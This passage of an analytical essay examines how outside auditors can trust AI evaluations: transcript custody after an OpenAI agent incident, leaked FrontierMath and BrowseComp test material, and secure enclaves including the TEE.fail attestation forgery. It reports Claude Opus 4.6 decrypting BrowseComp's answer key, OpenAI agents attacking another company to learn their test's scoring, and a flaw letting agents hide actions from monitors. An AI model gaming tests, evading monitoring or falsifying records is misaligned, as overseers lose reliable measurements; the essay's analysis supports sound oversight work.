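The team did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The team could have measured the problem by planting falsifications in some transcripts and counting how many the model missed, much as the Lausanne laboratory tested its examiners with blind samples of bottle caps. A model from another developer would at least have had no part in the incident, although OpenAI would have had to let it access the transcripts.

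### Access by invitation

Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms cannot be truly independent. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told the press that the inquiry had covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more revealing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

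Wijk and colleagues concede part of the point in a footnote, saying they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when asked, and that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent".

OpenAI considerably widened the investigators' access, and the extra transcripts changed the findings. But it could have refused, and the investigators had little leverage beyond the right to describe what was missing. A company with more to hide might have withheld the other 1,000 transcripts and accepted an embarrassing paragraph about incomplete data.

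The precedent has looked weaker since October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. OpenAI said that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs may tell investigators less, and METR's team had relied on staff to explain how OpenAI assembled the data.

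METR and Redwood had also accepted stricter terms for a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they published only a broad summary, while OpenAI received a 61-page report, and that they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers therefore might not know that there was a gap to allow for. The review found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, so OpenAI's logs may be incomplete even when OpenAI hands over everything it has.

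#### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

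A formal attestation works a little like a cryptographic commitment. OpenAI cannot later change its account without contradicting a signed statement, although the statement could still be false. The right to report a refusal to attest may be more useful, because readers can then see which claims OpenAI was unwilling to vouch for.

These terms still leave OpenAI a good deal of control over what Apollo sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and can choose which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the objection is based on Apollo's own announcement. Thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's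 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Falsified transcripts and withheld ones

Safeguards against an agent falsifying its transcript need to differ from safeguards against a company withholding transcripts, because the transcripts the company does supply may all be genuine.

The best protection against a deceptive agent is a second record that the agent cannot reach, like the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept. One system could log the commands that a model requests and the results it receives, while another, outside the agent's computer, logs the commands that actually run and the results they produce. The two logs would differ wherever an agent had swapped a command or added invented text to its results. Regularly sending fingerprints of both logs to outside witnesses, as some public logs do, would also expose later rewriting by the company or an agent with administrator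 access.

To detect whether a company has chosen which transcripts to hand over, investigators need a list of every run, fixed before anyone knows which runs will matter. OpenAI could have sent an outside custodian a daily list of run numbers with a fingerprint of each finished transcript. METR's team could then have picked transcripts from the list itself, and would have noticed if OpenAI left one out or substituted an edited version. The list would reveal how many runs there were, but not what the agents wrote. A company might resist disclosing even that number, given that OpenAI redacted some numerical details from the team's report on intellectual property grounds.

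Recovering a lost transcript would still require a full copy, like the whistleblower's copy of the Moscow database. A company might agree to that only if it could encrypt the copy and keep the key.

### Auditors due by the end of December

More outsiders will soon need records that AI companies hold. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that in late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord that promises "four layers of controls and audits", including audits by an external firm. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

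None of the commitments that Reuters lists specifies who must hold the logs or whether an auditor may keep a copy. The charter of the government's new AI task force reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A company could comply with such a law and still be the only holder of the evidence. METR proposed in July that investigators have access to complete transcripts after an incident, but this would not determine who keeps the records beforehand.

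The companies and their auditors could set custody terms in their contracts. An auditor hired this month could ask for a daily list of fingerprints from the first day of the job, before either side knows which runs the auditor will want to examine.

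## Held-back test questions: FrontierMath and BrowseComp

People who write test questions for AI models worry that developers have seen too much of the material, so many keep a holdout set, meaning questions or answers that the developers under test do not get. FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and BrowseComp, a test of web research, both held something back. But OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, which are used to test its models, and BrowseComp's encrypted answers were on the public web alongside the key.

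### Why a leaked question inflates a score

People care about a test score mainly because it predicts how a model will do on questions outside the test. Suppose a model can solve 20 per cent of problems of a certain kind. On a test of 300 such problems, it should get about 60 right. If the developer has trained it on 90 of the test problems and it remembers every answer, it will get those 90 right plus about 42 of the other 210. Its score will then be about 44 per cent, though it may be no better than before at problems it has never seen.

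Researchers call this contamination. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, found that the 2024 questions from AIME, an American school competition, had significantly contaminated most leading models. It judged those questions unsuitable for measuring what the models could do.

*MathArena* also counts it as contamination when a developer uses a test to tune a model or to choose between versions. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions, and chance variation in each version's score has a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be nearly four points above the versions' true level. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, the score will be too high and would fall on fresh questions, even though the developer never trained on the test.

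*MathArena* tests models on competitions held after their release, so it doesn't need to keep the questions secret. But later models can train on those questions, which are therefore uncontaminated only for models that already exist.

### Asking a question gives it away

A developer's servers receive every test question in plain text, so Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, has had to send OpenAI problems it was withholding from the company. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on 48 of the hardest problems, including 20 that OpenAI was not supposed to have. Epoch's usual connection to the model kept timing out, so staff ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website.

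This didn't give OpenAI the solutions. Someone there would have had to deliberately pick the problems out of the ordinary traffic and then solve them, which the company could do with its strong models and staff mathematicians.

A tester can avoid the developer's servers if the developer has published the model's weights. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security". The model did as well on public tests there as on DeepSeek's own servers. However, the connection failed so often that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems. Epoch also still had to trust Fireworks. Most of the strongest models have secret weights, so the tester has to use the developer's servers or something like the enclave in the Gemini test.

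Testers usually rely on the developer's promise instead. Some developers, including OpenAI, offer certain customers a service that does not retain their prompts, and a contract can forbid training on them. These promises are worth having. If a server discards each prompt after answering it, the prompt can't accidentally end up in a later training set. A deliberate breach would involve employees who might object or tell a journalist, and the contract gives the tester grounds to sue.

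But a tester querying the model remotely cannot tell whether the server kept a copy of the questions, because the model's answer is the same either way. Even an on-site inspector can only check the settings and storage that the developer chooses to show. To prove a breach, the tester would probably need training data or experiment records, and the developer holds both.

### Who owned FrontierMath

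Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. Each problem would take a specialist hours or days. The answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so a program can mark them and a guess is very unlikely to be right. Epoch told the contributors not to email the problems or put them into shared online editors, and had them sign confidentiality agreements. The best models at the time solved no more than 2 per cent of the problems.

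On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's support for the test became public the same day, when a revised version of Epoch's paper briefly acknowledged it. Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support.

Epoch set out the terms in January 2025, after someone complained about the secrecy on the online forum LessWrong. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

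Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement to the public. It asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch told some of them, but not systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called this a mistake and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open, particularly with the mathematicians.

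Contributors' precautions, such as keeping their problems out of email, therefore gave no protection against the company with the most to gain from the answers, because it was entitled to them by contract.

#### The promise not to train

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Critics urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would be much comfort, since it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept to it.

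As Besiroglu described it, OpenAI's promise covered only training, so the company could have kept it and still used FrontierMath scores to decide which version of a model to develop further. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, made a broader denial, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1.

The dates make this fairly plausible for o3, because OpenAI announced the model only six weeks after Epoch announced the test. They don't make it plausible for later models, whose developers had months or years to use the problems. Besiroglu's other defence was that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests. That's true of researchers who need to know whether a method works, but a company announcing a record score also has other interests.

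#### The unfinished holdout set

Besiroglu also defended the arrangement by pointing to a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, which he said let Epoch verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing this set. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout problems.

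Epoch's clarification supports Glazer's version. In the opening summary, Epoch mentions a 50-question holdout set as though it already existed, but further down it writes that it is "finalizing" the set. No holdout test had confirmed the o3 score in January.

The clarification also narrowed what "unseen" meant. OpenAI would receive and own the statements of the 50 problems but would not receive the solutions. Withholding the solutions would stop a model from memorising the answer key, but OpenAI could still hire specialists to solve the problems. At hours or days per problem, a small team could probably solve all 50 in a few weeks.

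A seal could not have shown whether OpenAI misused the main set, because OpenAI had permission to open it. The most useful evidence would have been OpenAI's own records of its training data and experiments.

#### Two scores for one model

OpenAI, not Epoch, ran the test that produced o3's score of 25.2 per cent. The test used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch says that OpenAI may also have used more computing power or better software around the model.

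In the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, recalls that Glazer was shocked by the score and expected o3 to win gold easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The writer later decided that they had both read too much into it. A member of Epoch's team commented on the post that o3-mini, a smaller model, had scored 11 per cent in Epoch's own test. OpenAI had announced two figures for each model, one of 10 per cent or less and one of at least 25 per cent, and Epoch did not know what explained the higher figures.

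OpenAI's lower figure for o3-mini is close to Epoch's, which suggests that the higher one came from extra computing power or a different setup. The gap is therefore not evidence of cheating. But people who could not see the problems and didn't know how OpenAI had run the test had little chance of working out what 25 per cent meant.

### Comparing problems OpenAI has with problems it lacks

The holdout set allows a statistical check. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions the company holds, they should score higher on those problems than on the held-out ones.

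Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes what OpenAI could access as of early 2026. The test then had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 48 research-level problems in Tier 4. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions, but it had to send the problems to OpenAI's servers during tests.

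| OpenAI model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch correctly notes that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant, but the check is weak. With only 53 held-back solutions in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 25-point advantage on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had to a 5-point disadvantage. The comparison also can't detect practice on the problem statements, because OpenAI had all of them.

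The Tier 4 results show the opposite pattern, and Epoch concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". The most likely reason for the gap is that the 20 held-back problems happen to be easier, which could mask a modest leak. If a model with no access to leaked problems would solve 10 per cent of the other 28 and half of the 20, a leak that raised the first figure to 18 per cent would produce exactly GPT-5.2 Pro's result.

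Epoch could check this against results from Google or Anthropic models, whose developers never had any of the solutions. If those models also do much better on the 20 problems than on the 28, the 20 are probably easier. It would be more suspicious if OpenAI's models did unusually well on the 28 compared with rivals of similar overall strength. The samples are small, but Epoch could pool the results of many models.

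### What secrecy hid from the test's authors

Keeping FrontierMath private protected it from contamination, but also prevented nearly everyone who might have found a mistake in it from seeing it. OpenAI was the only developer that could check the answer key.

When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI estimated that 7 per cent of its problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch wrote in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent, but assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one of them was wrong and had marked correct answers from several OpenAI models as incorrect.

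Epoch then had AI models help review the whole test. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. After human checks, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which is 42 per cent of the original 350 and six times the estimate at launch.

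Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". The ranking of models stayed much the same on the corrected test, but scores rose across the board. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. Readers had therefore been underestimating the models for a year and a half. In October 2025 Epoch had guessed that the models of the day would never solve more than 70 per cent of the problems, even with repeated attempts, but errors in the test were presumably part of the reason for that limit.

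If the test had been public, outside mathematicians would probably have found and reported its errors sooner. The problems would also have been in training data within months. I don't think Epoch was wrong to choose secrecy, but a secret test needs someone to do the checking that the public would otherwise do. Epoch could have paid mathematicians who hadn't helped write the problems to solve a random sample from scratch. With a true error rate near 42 per cent, a sample of 20 would contain about eight faulty problems on average, and checkers who caught every fault would have well under a 1 per cent chance of finding two or fewer.

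AI review makes this sort of checking much cheaper, but it can also leak the test. A reviewer usually needs the solution as well as the problem, so if the reviewing model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives more than it would during an ordinary test.

The old errors might help to detect a leak. A model that had memorised the original key would sometimes give the key's wrong answer. Epoch could check old results to see whether OpenAI's models did this more often than other companies' models. It would have to leave out problems where the mistake was a natural one, because a model might make the same mistake without having seen the key.

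The corrected test has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

#### Tests with no answer key

Epoch AI has since built tests that have no secret solutions. To solve the problems on its *FrontierMath* open problems page, a model must find results that no mathematician has yet found, and a program checks each attempt. Epoch sells access to these programs and commits to granting it "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity", which avoids the arrangement that caused the trouble with OpenAI.

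Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems whose solutions must pass a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs. No solutions exist yet that could leak, and outsiders can inspect the problems. Translating a problem into Lean can still introduce errors. Epoch had AI translate 18 of the 68 and warns that there may be mistakes.

This works in mathematics because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. An auditor testing whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon usually needs prepared questions and marking instructions, and cannot safely publish them.

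### BrowseComp's encrypted answers

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Models must search the web during the test, so answers that search engines could read would ruin it. The public release contains the answers in encrypted form and includes the decryption key in its code, so that anyone can run the test and mark the results.

This keeps people from reading the answers by accident, and a program that collects web pages for training data will pick up only gibberish. Anyone who decides to read the answers still can, a bit like crossword answers printed upside down at the bottom of the page.

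According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the model had worked out which test it was taking on two of the 1,266 questions and recovered the answers. It confirmed one answer by an ordinary search and submitted the other without doing so. In 16 other cases it tried the same approach and failed for technical reasons.

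Anthropic did not treat this as a failure of alignment, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That reading of the instructions is fair, though a student who found the answer key during an exam would probably know not to use it. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because it had caused no actual harm.

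#### Correcting the score

The effect on the score was tiny. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that a better cheating detector flagged 11 answers from the test in which several copies of the model worked together. Two of these must be the decrypted ones, and the other nine presumably came from answers leaked on to ordinary web pages. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight right, so the score fell by three questions, from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

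Anthropic used a stricter rule for the test in which one copy worked alone. The detector flagged three answers, and Anthropic marked all three wrong without a second attempt, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. The same rule would have lowered the group's score to about 85.9 per cent. Running the questions again is probably the better way to estimate ability, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to find it honestly, but marking them wrong gives a developer more reason to guard against cheating.

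The small correction is only as reliable as the detector. Anthropic's original detector had missed these answers, and in February the company had already found three missed cases of cheating on another test, Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic also ran the test, kept the transcripts and searched them itself. It deserves credit for publishing the result, but an outsider with only the score would not have known that anything was wrong.

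BrowseComp's encryption could not reveal the problem either, and only the transcripts showed what the model had done.

#### Keeping out a capable reader

The encryption did its original job reasonably well, which was to keep people and web crawlers from reading the answers by accident. It could not stop a reader who was able to recognise the test and use the published key. Test designers could overlook this weakness while models lacked the skill to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and developers have released considerably stronger models since. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company mainly to learn how their own test would be scored. Anthropic advises treating the integrity of tests as a continuing contest rather than a problem designers can solve once.

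To keep out a capable reader, someone has to hold the key where the model cannot reach it. The obvious arrangement is for a trusted intermediary to run a marking service that accepts a model's answers and returns only a total score. Returning a mark for each question would let a developer reconstruct the answers by guessing repeatedly, so the service would also need to limit the number of attempts. Publishing hashes of the answers would be cheaper, but a model could recover short answers by hashing its guesses.

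Moving BrowseComp's current answers to a marking service would not help much, because people may already have copies of the encrypted file and its key. BrowseComp would need new questions.

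## Model weights and test prompts sealed in a secure enclave

Epoch had to show OpenAI its withheld FrontierMath problems because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. Outside auditors who tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in 2026 also sent their prompts to a computer owned by the developer, but the prompts went into a secure enclave that was supposed to stop even Google from reading them. The auditors could not inspect the computer, so they needed another way to verify that the enclave was genuine and that its software would not leak data.

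### Keys, measurements and attestation

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they do not entirely trust. Without an enclave, the company could read anything its machines process, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave guards against both.

A processor maker such as Intel or AMD puts secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip, provided the secret numbers have never leaked.

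Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. No software can read this key, so a cloud employee who copied the memory would get only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption hides the data, but the auditor also needs to know which software will handle it. The chip identifies that software in an attestation, which the auditor should check before sending anything.

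1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, up to the application itself. These hashes are known as measurements.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public, for receiving messages.
3. The auditor sends the enclave a random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the new public key and the random number.
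5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It checks that the random number is in the report, because otherwise somebody could be replaying an old one. It then compares the measurements with those of the software it expects.
6. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts its prompts so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them.

The developer makes the same checks before it sends the model weights.

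A measurement is a long number, so to check it the auditor has to know in advance what it should be. The best way to find out is a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into exactly the same file every time. This lets the auditor build the software from its public source code and compute the expected measurement. Auditors without the skill to do this still benefit, because a single honest outsider who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch would expose a substitution. If the software is secret, the auditor has to get the expected measurement from whoever wrote it, and can confirm only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura, *Attestable Audit*, 2026).

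A correct measurement doesn't help if the software is unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, which an administrator could use to change the program after the chip had signed the report. Enclave developers therefore remove remote login and support for a keyboard and screen.

The auditor also has to trust the chip maker. The lowest layers of software, including the chip's firmware, are secret, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. This weakness is limited because the host cannot give one auditor a special version of these layers, and an auditor can refuse to use a chip whose version is too old.

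Most measurements describe the software as it was when the enclave started. Imamura notes that checking what happens afterwards takes a further system, such as one that logs a hash of each file the operating system opens. Such checks could matter if the model under test tries to interfere with the test. A change made in memory after the start doesn't alter the original measurements, so designers would have to add repeated checks that the model could not switch off. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once, but this would require those repeated checks.

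### When both sides have secrets

A cloud customer only has to keep its data from the host, but in an audit two users of the same enclave must also keep secrets from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. To solve it with an enclave, both read a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and then each send in a balance. The program outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down.

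This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But a developer may not want an auditor to read the code that runs its model, and an auditor may want to hide how it analyses the answers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions do basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and cannot send data anywhere. A program inside the enclave checks that the hidden code follows this rule. The auditor then knows that the developer's hidden code cannot send the test prompts to the developer, even though the auditor cannot see how that code combines the functions.

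### The Gemini pilot

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing ways for outsiders to test secret models protected the evaluators' privacy particularly poorly. The Gemini pilot was an attempt to protect both sides. It ran on a Google Cloud computer with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a graphics chip that can work as part of an enclave. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was small enough to run on this hardware. At its release, Google called it the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

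The reserve prompts came from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety test. MLCommons (2026) says that the first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, and that it keeps some prompts in reserve so it can rotate them.

OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. According to Trask and colleagues, the only special power this gives the host is to switch the enclave off. Each side requests an attestation. Either can upload a dummy model or dummy prompts so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones. Both then upload their real files and code. Nothing runs until each side has read and approved the other's code, except for any blacked-out parts. The enclave then sends the results to whichever side they agreed on beforehand.

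In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its own staff graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the prompts or responses, and that AVERI could not see the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model separately, using its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

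Under this arrangement, Google cannot check the grading. If AVERI's staff misread an answer or applied the rules too strictly, Google has no transcript to support an objection. FrontierMath had a similar problem, since few outsiders could see its questions and many errors went unnoticed. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so nothing was at stake this time, but a developer that could lose a contract over a bad score would want a way to appeal. MLCommons already knows the prompts, so it could regrade a random sample of the answers. AVERI would first have to publish a hash of all the answers so that it could not change any before the review.

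#### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had tried the same idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used no secret material from either side. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential data.

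The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The Gemini team also found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

The 2024 trial nevertheless divided roles better than the Gemini pilot, which protected real secrets but was hosted by the company whose model was under test. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft hosted the enclave on its cloud and, with Nvidia, ran the services that checked the attestation, but it owned neither the model nor the questions. The participants also approved all the code that the enclave would run, with nothing blacked out.

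### Google's part in the checks

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code and that the approved list of functions could not cover all of it. This gap is serious because a model has to read the prompts in plain text to answer them. Google's software exchanged data over local connections that do not use the network, which probably reduced the risk, but AVERI could not confirm that the uninspected code did nothing else.

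Google also supplied the operating system inside the enclave. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but each build uses a private signing key, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. A matching measurement showed that the enclave was running a version Google had published. AVERI had to trust Google and the outside validators that this version came from the public source code.

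In the full design, each side checks the chip's report for itself, but in the pilot, Google's services signed and verified the report. This may be the easiest shortcoming to fix, as long as Google can give auditors the original reports from the Intel and Nvidia chips. AVERI could then check them against the chip makers' certificates.

OpenMined was not fully independent of Google either. It lists Google among its early funders, and Andrew Trask, lead author on the pilot's technical report, is affiliated with both. These ties are less worrying than the hidden code, because PySyft is open source, so anyone can look for flaws in it.

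#### Would cheating take a conspiracy?

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, so an auditor who thinks this unlikely can be very confident that its data is safe. The argument is fairly convincing when the cloud company is not a party to the audit, because a chip maker such as Intel would be risking its whole enclave business to help the cloud company read a few thousand test questions.

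The argument that cheating would require collusion doesn't hold for the pilot, because Google could in principle have cheated without Intel's help. Its uninspected code could have copied the prompts out, or its verification service could have validated an enclave that did not exist. Collusion is necessary only if everything else works as designed, including the enclave software and the attestation checks, and the pilot relied on Google for part of both.

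There is no sign that Google cheated, and it had little reason to risk its cloud business for a better score on its cheapest model. The pilot also gave AVERI more than the usual promise not to keep prompts, which an engineer can break by accident, for example by leaving logging switched on. To get the prompts out of the enclave, someone would probably have had to write code for the purpose or tamper with the verification, so the enclave protected well against carelessness. Isaac and colleagues go further, saying that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but this is true only if Google's own software and services worked as described.

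### Forged attestations for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers announced the TEE.fail attack, which works on a properly configured enclave if the attacker has physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe how they recorded the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory by placing a device between the two. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy.

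The encryption in these chips is deterministic, so the same data in the same memory location always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers used the resulting patterns to extract the attestation keys from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security. They could then sign false reports about software that was not in an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's checks by presenting an attestation from a different computer. A related attack extracted a secret key from inside an enclave on AMD's newest server chips. According to SecurityWeek, similar attacks had previously worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on the Intel and AMD enclaves that Nvidia's graphics chips rely on. The Gemini pilot used this combination of Intel and Nvidia technology.

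An auditor who received a forged report would find nothing wrong with it. The signature would match a genuine certificate, the random number would be the right one, and the forger could copy the expected measurements from the public source code. The report would also contain a public key chosen by the forger, who could then read everything the auditor sent. Reproducible builds would not help, because the auditor can use them to work out what the measurements should be but not to check whether the report is genuine.

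Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no countermeasures. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change how its existing chips encrypt memory. When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

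The chip makers' position is reasonable for most customers. A hospital that rents a computer from a cloud company mainly worries about hackers and careless administrators, and can rely on the company to keep strangers out of the building. In an audit, the building's owner may be the suspect, and an AI developer can easily afford $1,000. Johnston describes much the same problem in nuclear inspection, which he calls the "backwards security problem."

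Google would hardly have needed a physical attack in the pilot, since its own services checked the attestation. Physical attacks matter more once those other weaknesses are fixed. They are also a reason not to let the auditor host the enclave, because an auditor with physical access to the machine might be able to extract the weights. Trask and colleagues say that hosting confers no special power apart from switching the enclave off, but this is true only if the host does not tamper with the hardware.

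### Finding out where the machine is

An attestation identifies the software running on a chip, but not where the chip is or who has physical access to it. Several researchers have tried to supply this information.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) link the enclave's attestation to a report from another security component in the same computer. The cloud company issues the certificate for that component, so someone running the software on a home computer cannot produce a matching pair of reports. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

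Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simpler method. Each chip has a unique identity number. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing its chip's number, and the auditor checks that this number matches the one in the attestation. A forger using a key stolen from a machine at home would fail this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the home machine's number. The check takes about five milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

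AMD already lets cloud companies prove that a machine is theirs, and Intel offers any owner a similar scheme for Intel chips. Intel describes its scheme as a countermeasure to physical attacks, according to Sakurai, though it considers those attacks out of scope. TEE Anchor works with chips from several makers.

Both proposals deal with an outsider who pretends a machine is in a secure data centre. Neither would have helped AVERI much, because a certificate from Google would have proved that the machine was in a building Google could physically access. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

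Imamura addresses this more directly, arguing that a third party with no incentive to attack either side should provide the machine. Imamura suggests cloud companies, but a neutral one may be hard to find for the largest models. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI businesses, so Google might hesitate to put Gemini's weights on their computers. A university or government data centre might suit both sides better, if it had enough of the right chips.

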